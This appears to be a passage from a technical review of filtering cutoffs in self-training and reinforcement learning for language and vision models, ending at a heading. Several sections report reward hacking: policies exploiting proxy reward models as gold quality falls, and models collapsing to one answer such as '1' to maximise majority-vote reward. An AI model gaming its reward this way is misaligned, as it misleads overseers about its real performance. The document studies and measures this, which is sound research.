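| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
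| 1.3B, LibriSpeech | 69.7 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 39,566 | 20,942 |
| 1.3B, larger set | 69.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 131,071 | 113,243 |
| 7B, LibriSpeech | 75.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 63,107 | 71,944 |
| 7B, larger set | 75.4 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 234,195 | 262,929 |

The second round helped in all four cases. But on a harder version of the test, with more tempting wrong endings, it lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 0.9 points for the two LibriSpeech models and raised it by 1.0 and 2.5 points for the other two. Lin and colleagues ran the third round only for the 7B model on LibriSpeech. T-StoryCloze accuracy had levelled off by then, while the other measures were at their best.

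The same higher cutoffs had opposite effects on the amount of data for the two models. With LibriSpeech prompts, the share of prompts that produced a usable pair fell from 16% to 8.5% for the small model but rose from 26% to 29% for the large one. Fewer continuations reach 4 than reach 3, but many more qualify as rejected, since 2 was the most common score before training. The large model had also improved enough to produce plenty of 4s.

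Align-SLM has the same confound as ReST. The second round raised the cutoffs, but it also used fresh samples from a better policy and added more training. Lin and colleagues describe no second round with the original cutoffs of 3 and 1, so the gain can't be attributed to the higher cutoffs. One round on the larger set worked about as well, scoring 76.7% and 85.6%, against 76.1% and 85.6% for two rounds on LibriSpeech. However, training on the larger set also ran for three times as many steps.

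The choice of score had a clearer effect. Lin and colleagues replaced the Mistral score with perplexity, which measures how predictable the transcript is to a text model. The small model's perplexity improved greatly, but its T-StoryCloze accuracy fell from 69.7% to 67.7%.

For the 7B model after two rounds on LibriSpeech, different judges disagreed about how its continuations compared with the original audiobooks.

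| Judge | Before training | After two rounds | Original audiobook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, used in the filter | 2.03 | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| GPT-4o | 2.70 | 3.56 | 4.25 |
| Human listeners | 3.48 | 3.73 | 3.50 |

All three scales run from 1 to 5. The listeners heard a resynthesised version of the original speech. Both the listeners' and Mistral's ratings were higher for the meaningfulness of the trained model's continuations than for that of the originals. Lin and colleagues attribute this to audiobook passages depending on wider context. The trained model scored 1.19 points higher than the untrained model in Mistral's ratings, but only 0.25 points higher in the listeners' ratings. The listeners didn't rate the model after a single round, so their scores don't show whether raising the cutoffs helped.

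### Later rounds without a higher cutoff

A second round can bring large gains with the same filter. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) adapted ReST to programming problems and kept its cutoffs fixed across rounds. The policy writes 30 programs per problem, and the reward is mainly the share of tests that a program passes. The filter drops problems whose rewards hardly vary (a standard deviation below 0.05). If the best program for a remaining problem scores at least 0.9, the method uses some of that program's opening lines as additional starting points. The policy then trains with GRPO, writing its own continuations from the problem statement or from these opening lines.

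Qwen3-8B's average score on six programming tests rose from 50.3% to 60.4% in the first round and 65.5% in the second. Plain GRPO reached 56.6% and 59.0%. The second round added five points without a higher cutoff, which is a reason to doubt that the higher cutoffs in Align-SLM were essential.

Zhoubian and colleagues also varied the reward cutoff in short training runs. Cutoffs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave scores of 13.4%, 13.8% and 14.0% on APPS problems. The small differences are unsurprising, because the method takes only the best program for each problem whatever the cutoff, and a lower cutoff just adds problems whose best program is poor.

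Another of their experiments compared a fixed filter with a schedule that moved gradually from easy problems to hard ones. The fixed filter dropped only the problems whose answers had nearly identical rewards. Both versions started from the same Qwen3-8B model and trained for 2,000 updates, with the same reward and the same number of answers per problem. ReST and Align-SLM lack this kind of controlled comparison.

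| Training | APPS | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| Easy-to-hard schedule | 18.9 | 41.8 |
| Fixed filter | 19.3 | 42.9 |

The scores are the percentage of tests passed for APPS and the percentage of problems solved for BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. The schedule did no better than the fixed filter, though the differences were small. A rising cutoff could still behave differently, because the schedule changed the problems rather than the cutoff.

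### Rising cutoffs in online reinforcement learning

Several recent methods train vision-language models, which take both images and text, to draw a box around an object, and raise a cutoff during training. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect box scores 1. The cutoff turns this score into the reward that GRPO trains on.

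A strict cutoff is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail. With eight boxes per image and a 5% chance that each passes, 66% of groups contain no success. If a looser cutoff raises that chance to 30%, only 6% do. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes, and once 95% of boxes pass, 66% of groups are of this kind. Raising the cutoff then makes some boxes fail, so GRPO can learn from more of the groups. A method that imitates accepted answers can still train on a group in which everything passes, so it doesn't need a higher cutoff for this purpose.

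Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MedLoc-R1*, applied this idea to medical images, where the objects are often small and have blurred edges. Their cutoff starts at 0.3 and has a target of 0.8. With their default step sizes it goes through 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70 on the way. It rises only when three conditions hold over the most recent training steps:

- enough boxes pass the current cutoff;
- the pass rate is stable from step to step;
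- the average IoU is at least 0.10 above the cutoff.

If any condition fails, the cutoff stays where it is. The required pass rate falls as the cutoff rises, because the schedule could otherwise get stuck at the harder levels. On skin photographs, X-rays and ultrasound images, Yang and colleagues report more accurate boxes and more stable training than with GRPO baselines.

Keeping the cutoff too low can also greatly reduce performance. *OPERA* (2026) trained a system to find objects in videos from written descriptions and compared several fixed IoU cutoffs. On a standard measure that combines the overlap and outline accuracy of the marked region, the system scored 53.3 with a cutoff of 0.5 but only 26.7 with a cutoff of 0.3, even though its training reward in the second case settled at a fairly high 0.75. The system had learned to draw boxes that were too big. For example, a 180-by-180-pixel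 box around a 100-by-100-pixel object has an IoU of 0.31, which passes a cutoff of 0.3 but falls well short of 0.5.

*One RL to See Them All* (2025) avoids both problems by raising the cutoff in three stages, the last of which requires an almost exact match. A box below the current cutoff earns nothing for accuracy, and a box above it earns its IoU. The 7B model scored 38.3 on MEGA-Bench, a broad collection of visual tasks, up from 35.1 before training. That gain reflects the whole training method, which covered eight kinds of task, including mathematics and reading text in images.

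These results favour raising the cutoff more clearly than the translation results do, which may be due to the difference in scoring. IoU compares each box with a known correct one, so a higher score means a better box. The exploitable answers are those that barely pass a loose cutoff, and raising the cutoff removes them. Metric X had no correct translation to compare with, and some poor translations could score as high as excellent ones, so raising the cutoff was much less effective at removing poor translations.

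## Experiments that relax or adapt the cutoff

Researchers tried both raising and lowering the cutoff in semi-supervised image classification before the question came up for language models. In this setting, a classifier starts with a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. It predicts labels for the unlabelled images, then trains on its most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels. The cutoff applies to the classifier's own confidence, so no answer key or separate reward model catches its mistakes.

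### Fixed, rising and falling cutoffs for images

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) kept the cutoff at 0.95 throughout training. The classifier labels a lightly altered copy of an image. If its confidence reaches the cutoff, it learns to give a heavily distorted copy the same label. With 250 labelled images, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Few predictions pass at first, and more pass as the classifier grows confident, so a fixed cutoff may provide an easy-to-hard curriculum by itself. In a sensitivity test on one set of 250 labels, cutoffs of 0.97 and 0.99 did nearly as well as 0.95, but a low cutoff reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

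*Dash* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tightens the filter during training. It scores each pseudo-label by its loss, the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives it, and keeps labels whose loss is below a limit that shrinks by a constant factor at every step. A limit of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 37%, a limit of 0.5 to 61%, and a limit of 0.05 to 95%, which is about FixMatch's cutoff. On CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, Dash selected more correct labels than FixMatch. It also accepted more wrong labels early on, but fewer after several passes through the data. The number of unlabelled images that Dash examines grows by the same factor as the limit shrinks, which helps to offset the larger share that the stricter filter rejects.

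Curriculum labelling trains a classifier first on easy images and later on harder ones. *PTCL* (2025) cites Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues as using a confidence cutoff to find the easy ones. If confidence measures ease, moving from easy to hard means lowering the cutoff over time rather than raising it. A developer might train on the fifth of the images that the classifier labels most confidently, then on two fifths, and eventually on all of them.

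Both schedules account for early pseudo-labels being unreliable. Dash accepts many of them and drops the wrong ones later, while curriculum labelling leaves out doubtful images until the classifier has improved.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) changes the filter's criterion during training instead of its cutoff. A reward model estimates the probability that each of two answers to a question is good. It first trains on pairs with one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few such pairs remain (fewer than 600 on one dataset), it switches to pairs whose probabilities differ by a set margin, and training stops when those run short too. A pair at 0.95 and 0.60 meets only the second criterion. Starting from 15% of the human labels, the whole loop improved the reward models by 7.88% on average, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of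 changing the criterion.

### How B-STaR chooses its settings

B-STaR chooses a new cutoff and a new sampling temperature in each round. Zeng and colleagues designed it after training Mistral-7B on its own solutions to MATH problems for nine rounds with fixed settings. When the only filter was an answer check, the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. The chance of finding at least one correct solution among many samples rose at first, then fell almost to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, helped preserve variety.

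The resulting reward is the sum of a score for the final answer (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the process model's score for the weakest step, which is rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The filter keeps solutions whose reward exceeds the cutoff. Correct solutions can score from 0 to 2 and wrong ones from −1 to 1, so a cutoff of 0 keeps nearly all the correct solutions and any wrong ones whose weakest step has a rescaled score above 0.

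To compare settings, Zeng and colleagues use what they call the balance score. For one problem, let n be the number of solutions kept, n′ the number of distinct correct solutions among them, and n⋆ the number of correct solutions wanted per problem. The balance score is

min(n′/n⋆, 1) × n′/n.

The first factor is low when there are too few correct solutions, and the second is low when too many of the kept solutions are wrong. Each round trains on 67,500 solutions to 11,500 problems, or just under six per problem, so n⋆ is 6. Correct solutions beyond the sixth don't raise the first factor, which limits the influence of easy problems.

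An invented example shows how the best cutoff can fall as the policy improves.

| Policy | Cutoff | Correct kept | Wrong kept | Balance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | strict | 3 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Weak | loose | 5 | 15 | 0.21 |
| Stronger | strict | 5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Stronger | loose | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |

The loose cutoff admits mostly errors when the policy is weak, but mostly correct solutions when it is stronger. But relaxing the cutoff doesn't always give a better score under the formula. If the strict cutoff admitted eight correct solutions and one wrong one from the stronger policy, its balance score would be 0.89, and it would again be the better choice.

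Before each round, B-STaR tests 168 combinations of temperature and cutoff on 600 training problems. The temperature ranges from 0.5 to 1.2 and the cutoff from −1 to 1, both in steps of 0.1. B-STaR then uses the combination with the highest average balance score on the full set of problems. The round itself draws 64 solutions per problem at one temperature, or 736,000 in total. If the search also draws 64 per problem at each of its eight temperatures, it needs another 307,200, though Zeng and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

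### The cutoff moved once

The table shows the settings that the search chose in the main run and in a second run with finer steps.

| Round | Temperature | Cutoff | Temperature, finer steps | Cutoff, finer steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.05 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.05 | −0.14 |
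| 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| 7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.05 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.05 | −0.06 |

In the main run, the cutoff fell from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and stayed there, while the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1 with one dip. The average balance score rose from 0.470 to 0.679. With finer steps, the cutoff drifted down to −0.15 and then rose in the last round. A higher temperature produces more wrong solutions for the filter to reject, so the acceptance rate could have fallen despite the lower cutoff.

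The published reward formula doesn't easily explain these cutoffs. Correct solutions score at least 0, so a cutoff below 0 adds only wrong solutions, which lower the balance score, and any correct ones that score exactly 0. Including those correct solutions could justify one small step below 0, but not a further drop to −0.15. Either very few solutions scored in that range, so the choice hardly mattered, or the experiments computed the reward somewhat differently.

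Zeng and colleagues also adapted the temperature and the cutoff one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent, starting with online RFT, a version of the loop that fixes the temperature at 1.0 and the cutoff at 0.

| Settings adapted | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Cutoff only | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Temperature only | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both | 53.8 | 27.8 |

When only the cutoff was adapted, the model solved seven more of the 500 MATH test problems, which could easily be chance. Adding the adaptive cutoff to an adaptive temperature gained 14 more MATH problems but only 0.7 points on GSM8K, where most of the improvement came from the temperature.

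Even the gain of 14 problems may not come from changing the cutoff during training. In the main run, B-STaR's cutoff was −0.1 in every round except the first. A run with an adaptive temperature and the cutoff fixed at −0.1 would test whether that one change mattered, but the published ablation that adapts only the temperature keeps the cutoff at 0.

In an appendix comparison, B-STaR did better than all 20 fixed combinations of four temperatures (0.5 to 1.1) and five cutoffs (−0.4 to 0.4). Zeng and colleagues also fixed the temperature at 1.1 and the cutoff at −0.1 for the whole run, the settings that B-STaR reached in its last round. Accuracy was 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH, lower than with the default settings. The timing of the settings therefore seems to matter, probably because a weak policy makes too many mistakes at a high temperature.

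B-STaR also solved more MATH problems when given 32 attempts at each. Its pass@32 was 67.2%, compared with 62.6% for online RFT with the same reward and 60.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Pass@32 rose throughout training with B-STaR but levelled off or fell with the other methods. On APPS (programming) and ARC-Challenge (science), where the reward was pass-or-fail, B-STaR could adapt only the temperature, but it still beat online RFT by 2.3 and 1.8 points respectively. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, its advantage over the best alternative shrank to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

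### A less favourable comparison

In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) reran B-STaR on Llama 3.2 3B with an answer check and no process reward model, which presumably left only the temperature to adapt. The table compares B-STaR's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a version of STaR that continued training from the latest policy. Both methods drew five answers per question.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | CLadder |
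| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STaR with five answers | 71.4 | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| B-STaR | 67.8 | 68.4 | 52.8 |

CLadder tests causal reasoning. Koh and colleagues caution that B-STaR might do much better with its process reward model. B-STaR may also need more answers per question, since Zeng and colleagues drew at least 32. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that adapting the temperature helps in general.

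AdaSTaR adapts which questions the policy trains on. Koh and colleagues found that ten rounds of ordinary STaR on ARC-Challenge used the hardest questions once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. Their method puts the least recently tried questions first and breaks ties in favour of harder ones. But training on harder questions increased the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning by 9% on average, as judged by GPT-4o. AdaSTaR therefore repeats easier questions while the policy is weak. After each round, it moves only a fraction of the questions it tried to the back of the queue, starting with the hardest. That fraction is the square of the policy's accuracy, so it is 25% at 50% accuracy and 81% at 90% accuracy.

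Scores on CLadder ranged from about 52% to 96% across similar methods, so including it distorts the averages. On the other five datasets, AdaSTaR averaged 74.2%, compared with 72.2% for the version of STaR it builds on and 71.5% for AdaSTaR without the repetition of easier questions. Relaxing the limit on difficulty as the policy improves seems to help a little, though the filter on answers stays the same.

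### Starting with the clearest comparisons

UDASA relaxes its filter within a single batch. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models*, had a model write five answers to each prompt and gave each answer an uncertainty score. The score combines three measures:

- how much the five answers differ from one another;
- the probability, according to a second model, that the answer doesn't follow from the prompt;
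- the probability, according to a safety classifier, that the answer is unsafe.

The answer with the lowest uncertainty becomes the preferred one, and another answer, chosen at random, becomes the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO in three stages. In the final version, the first stage uses pairs whose uncertainty differs by more than 0.7, the second uses gaps between 0.4 and 0.7, and the third uses gaps of 0.4 or less.

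Sun and colleagues compared different numbers of stages on LLaMA models. Harmlessness and helpfulness are scored from 1 to 10. The other columns show the percentages of answers that were truthful and informative and of film reviews that had a positive tone.

| Stages | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Positive tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5.9 | 6.1 | 64.3 | 71.8 |
| Two | 6.4 | 6.5 | 69.4 | 74.3 |
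| Three | 7.0 | 7.2 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Four | 6.8 | 6.9 | 72.1 | 79.4 |

Training in three stages did best on every task, but the comparison doesn't include a run in the opposite order, from unclear pairs to clear ones. Each stage also has its own warm-up and limit of one pass or 3,000 steps, so more stages can mean more training.

These scores average the ratings of GPT-4 and ten human annotators. GPT-4 and the annotators usually agreed closely, but the scores vary between experiments. The three-stage 7B model scores 7.0 for harmlessness in this comparison and 7.9 in the main results. Different cutoffs (0.3 and 0.6 here) may explain part of this 0.9-point gap, but the gap is nearly as large as the 1.1-point difference between one stage and three.

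In a sensitivity test on the 30B model, cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.7 gave the highest average of harmlessness and helpfulness. Sun and colleagues then used these cutoffs for their main results on the same two tasks, so those results may slightly overstate the method's performance.

It is also unclear how well the uncertainty score measures quality. A question doesn't normally imply its own answer, so the second measure may penalise informative answers. In the paper's example, the question is why water is wet, and the four answers include a sensible one with an uncertainty of 0.10 and the claim that water is a solid, with 0.39. The gap is only 0.29, so even this clear-cut pair would not be used until the last stage, which is meant for ambiguous comparisons.

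### A filter that loosens as rewards grow

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) filter out "reasoning theater", meaning reasoning that continues after the model could already have given the correct answer. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, estimates how much of each answer is theater. Answers whose average score reaches the cutoff earn no reward and don't contribute to the GRPO update, so a lower cutoff is stricter. The cutoff stayed at 0.2 for programming problems and 0.5 for the other tasks during training.

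An appendix proposes a cutoff that depends on the recent average reward r:

cutoff = 0.2 + 0.3 × (r − 0.1)/0.3,

with the result limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.5. Parekh and Goyal applied this formula afterwards to three saved versions of a policy, using accuracy in place of average reward. It gives a cutoff of 0.21 at an accuracy of 11% and 0.28 at 18%. At the second of these, the filter would have removed 21% of the answers, compared with 13% at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. They never trained a policy with the formula, so there is no evidence on whether it improves the result.

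The formula also makes the filter strictest when correct answers are scarce. On the programming problems, about 33% of the answers with the most theater were correct, compared with about 9% of those with the least, so a strict early filter would discard much of the reward the policy was receiving.

### Why ReST tightens and B-STaR relaxes

ReST changes its cutoff within a batch, while B-STaR changes its cutoff between batches. A developer could combine them by raising the cutoff within each batch and starting the next batch from a slightly lower one. A cutoff can also be relaxed within a batch, as in UDASA, but UDASA trains on each pair in only one stage, while ReST trains again on its top-scoring translations in every step.

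ReST and B-STaR also use different rewards. ReST used Metric X, a graded score with no natural boundary between good and bad translations, so making the filter more selective meant raising the cutoff. B-STaR's reward includes a full point for a correct final answer. At any cutoff near 0, whether the answer is correct determines whether most solutions are kept, and a small change in the cutoff affects relatively few of them.

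The amount of data available also affects which schedule works best. ReST had a large enough pool of translations to discard most of them. B-STaR aims for six correct solutions per problem, but 64 attempts at a hard problem may not produce that many. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) tested different fixed cutoffs for choosing programming problems. Removing the problems with the noisiest answers helped DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but too strict a cutoff left too few problems to learn from. The guarantee from Liu and colleagues has the same trade-off between data quality and quantity.

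Finally, ReST and B-STaR could choose different cutoffs for the same batch solely because they measure success differently. Suppose a cutoff of 0.7 keeps ten answers, nine of them correct, with an average reward of 0.80, while a cutoff of 0.9 keeps three, all correct, with an average reward of 0.95. The 0.9 cutoff is better by average reward, the measure ReST mainly used. B-STaR would choose 0.7 because, with n⋆ = 6, the balance score is 0.90 at that cutoff and 0.50 at 0.9.

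These differences are enough to explain why both papers report gains. Neither paper tested its schedule in reverse, so neither shows that its direction is better.

### An experiment that would decide between them

To test directly whether the order of cutoffs matters, one could train three copies of one policy for three rounds on the same prompts, with the same reward model and a fixed temperature. The first copy would keep the top 50%, 30% and 10% of its fresh answers in successive rounds, and the second would keep 10%, 30% and 50%. The third would keep about 25% in every round, which gives nearly the same overall selection. The order makes no difference in the ideal case, so any consistent difference between the first two copies would come from something the ideal case leaves out.

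The rising schedule would draw 6,000, then 10,000, then 30,000 answers to train on 3,000 in every round, and the falling schedule would draw the same numbers in reverse. Giving each method the same prompts isn't enough to equalise the training sets. In their audit of STaR-style training, Xu and colleagues gave several methods the same 256 competition problems per round. A majority vote kept 246 to 254 examples, while an answer check kept 205 to 220.

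To separate the effect of direction from that of loop level, the developer would repeat both schedules on a single fixed batch. The developer would measure accuracy and pass@k with an answer key that the filter never uses, to detect reward hacking and lost variety. If accuracy is around 25%, the test would need about 3,750 problems for a difference of two percentage points to equal two standard errors. Each schedule would also need several training runs to allow for variation between runs.

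A search of preprints posted since October 2025 found no study that ran this experiment. Parekh and Goyal leave even the simpler comparison, between their adaptive cutoff and a fixed one, to future work.

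## Experiments that measure true quality apart from the filter's score

A developer can't tell from the filter's score alone whether the policy is getting better or learning to exploit the filter. Researchers study the difference in experiments where they know the true quality of the answers but don't use it in training. On mathematics problems, they hide the answer key. For open-ended tasks, they replace human judges with a large reward model called the gold model. They train a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, and use only the proxy to score the policy's answers during selection or training. They can then check whether the gold score rises along with the proxy score.

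### How far selection can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the gold-model design. Their gold model had six billion parameters, and their proxies had between three million and three billion. As they selected more strongly on the proxy score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β·d),

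where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose own score is set to zero. The constant α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. They chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-147. In the ideal case, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to a single round of best-of-64, and four rounds to best-of-256, so the gold score peaks between the third and fourth rounds.

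| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 6 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 |
| 8 | best-of-65,536 | 10.09 | 0.65 |

The curve of true quality is flat near its peak, so training for one round too many loses almost nothing. By the eighth round, however, about a third of the gain is gone, and by the thirteenth the policy is worse than it was at the start, even though the proxy score rises throughout. The second Grow step in ReST raised the reward but not the human ratings, so it may have gone past a similar peak.

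Gao and colleagues fitted the law to one round of selection from a fixed policy, so applying it to repeated rounds is an extrapolation. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a peak at 4 nats for best-of-n doesn't show where the score would peak when training with a cutoff.

Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise in the proxy makes the true gain smaller than the apparent one, which lowers α. The decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may still score longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under more selection. A larger policy gained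 less from selection but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d × (α − β·log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Training without a separate reward model, as Align-SLM does with DPO, therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

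The peak also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The highest gold score grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This pattern held when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

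Their theory gives a matching upper limit. Roughly, selection can't raise the true reward by more than √(2K) or √(2·log M) standard deviations, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 360,000 squares it but raises the second limit by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M. Each extra round of best-of-4 can add as much as 1.4 nats to K, so by this rule the reward model needs about four times as many comparisons each time.

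### Retraining the reward model between rounds

All these experiments keep the proxy fixed. Many developers instead collect new human comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which is called iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues estimated its benefit from their law for reinforcement learning. If α and β stay constant and the distances covered in successive rounds add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.25, four rounds instead of one would add about 0.35d, but the loss from ordinary noise would remain.

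Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main proxy reward models had 70 million, and their gold reward model had seven billion. Each round added the gold model's comparisons of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They used eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four.

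In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed but did not close. In most setups, the gains flattened after three rounds.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds helped most. By the fourth round, a pooled reward model had four times as much data as one trained only on the latest comparisons. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all the rounds but kept the total at its original size, the model did only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone. The advantage of pooling seems to come from the amount of data rather than the mixture of old and new. The first reward models may have been especially weak, since Gao and colleagues found that theirs were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

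Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling when the models were small. But with proxies of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or using the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

Results also depended on the policy each round started from, and restarting from the original policy every time was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round carried over its damage, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement but couldn't repair the worst runs.

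This supports fine-tuning the original model each time, as STaR and ReST-EM do. But Wolf and colleagues used PPO without a filter, and their policies moved hundreds of nats, compared with about 4 for best-of-147. Filtered training may do less damage per round, which would make continuing from the latest policy less risky.

### Filters based on the model's own votes

A majority vote can score samples without a reward model or an answer key. The policy answers a problem many times, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Agreement among the answers is the proxy reward, and accuracy is the true reward.

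*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used such votes as the reward in online reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem. When it trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 older problems from the AIME competition, its peak accuracy on new problems matched what it reached when trained with the answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as agreement among the answers jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Accuracy on DAPO kept improving when the model trained with the answer key. Longer training on MATH with votes ended in a similar collapse.

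Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Early stopping.** Answers to 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, were enough to find the best point at which to stop.
- **Fixed votes.** Taking all the votes from the original model before training kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. Accuracy was close to that of training on all of DAPO with the answer key. The selection worked whether they measured ease by the model's pass rate, which requires the answers, or by the size of the majority, which doesn't.

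The second remedy is relevant to cutoff schedules because, when the votes come from the current policy, the standard changes as the policy does, and an answer can pass just because the policy has become more uniform. In this experiment, the changing standard had no clear advantage over the fixed one.

In one run in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 during training while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. The paper's remedy, applying the reward only to the reasoning and not to the words that state the final answer, reduced this drift.

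### Why larger problem sets can be riskier

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, rewarding agreement pushes the policy toward the answer it already favours, right or wrong. This explains why mistakes become permanent but not why different problems end up with the same answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but that reward hacking appeared consistently with 512 or more.

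Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to changes in the model's parameters that shift every answer in the same direction, for example by making "1" more probable. All the problems contribute training signal to such a shared change, while a change specific to one problem receives only that problem's share. With more problems, each takes longer to settle on its own answer, so the shared drift has more time to grow.

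In a simplified model with two possible answers and three votes per problem, a problem moves toward its leading answer at a speed proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the leading answer's probability. The speed reaches its maximum, F* = 0.096, at p = 0.79. Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

log(1/δ) / (λ² × log(F*/F)),

where δ is the initial size of the shared drift and λ is the strength of its effect on each problem. If p starts at 0.62, F is 0.057. If it starts at 0.73, F is 0.091, and the model can train on about nine times as many problems before collapsing. If every problem starts above 0.79, small shared drifts die out, however many problems there are.

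Selecting the easiest third of DAPO raises the starting p and also reduces the number of problems. That third still has about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 at which He and colleagues saw reward hacking. So the smaller number of problems alone is unlikely to explain why the selection worked, and the larger majorities probably mattered more.

Ding confirmed the predictions in simulations of the simplified model. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions made from the network before training were unreliable, because training changes how strongly problems affect one another.

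He et al. found the same rise and fall with several kinds of self-supplied reward, and its timing depended more on the starting model than on training settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, of the models tested, stayed stable under prolonged training with majority votes. The larger model from the same series collapsed on DAPO, so specialising in mathematics evidently isn't enough to keep a model stable.

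Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* that answers with high agreement often rested on wrong reasoning, even when the answers were right. They had the model estimate the probability that its own reasoning was correct and trained it to prefer the reasoning it rated highest. Across two models and four benchmarks, this method beat selection by majority vote by 0.3 to 3.2 points in six of eight comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The score still comes from the model itself, so it may fail in the same way over longer training.

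True labels help most where the majority vote is wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that obtaining true labels for these problems greatly reduced collapse. Its "oracle" strategy requires knowing which votes are wrong, so the result is closer to a best case than a usable method.

### Making the reward model pessimistic

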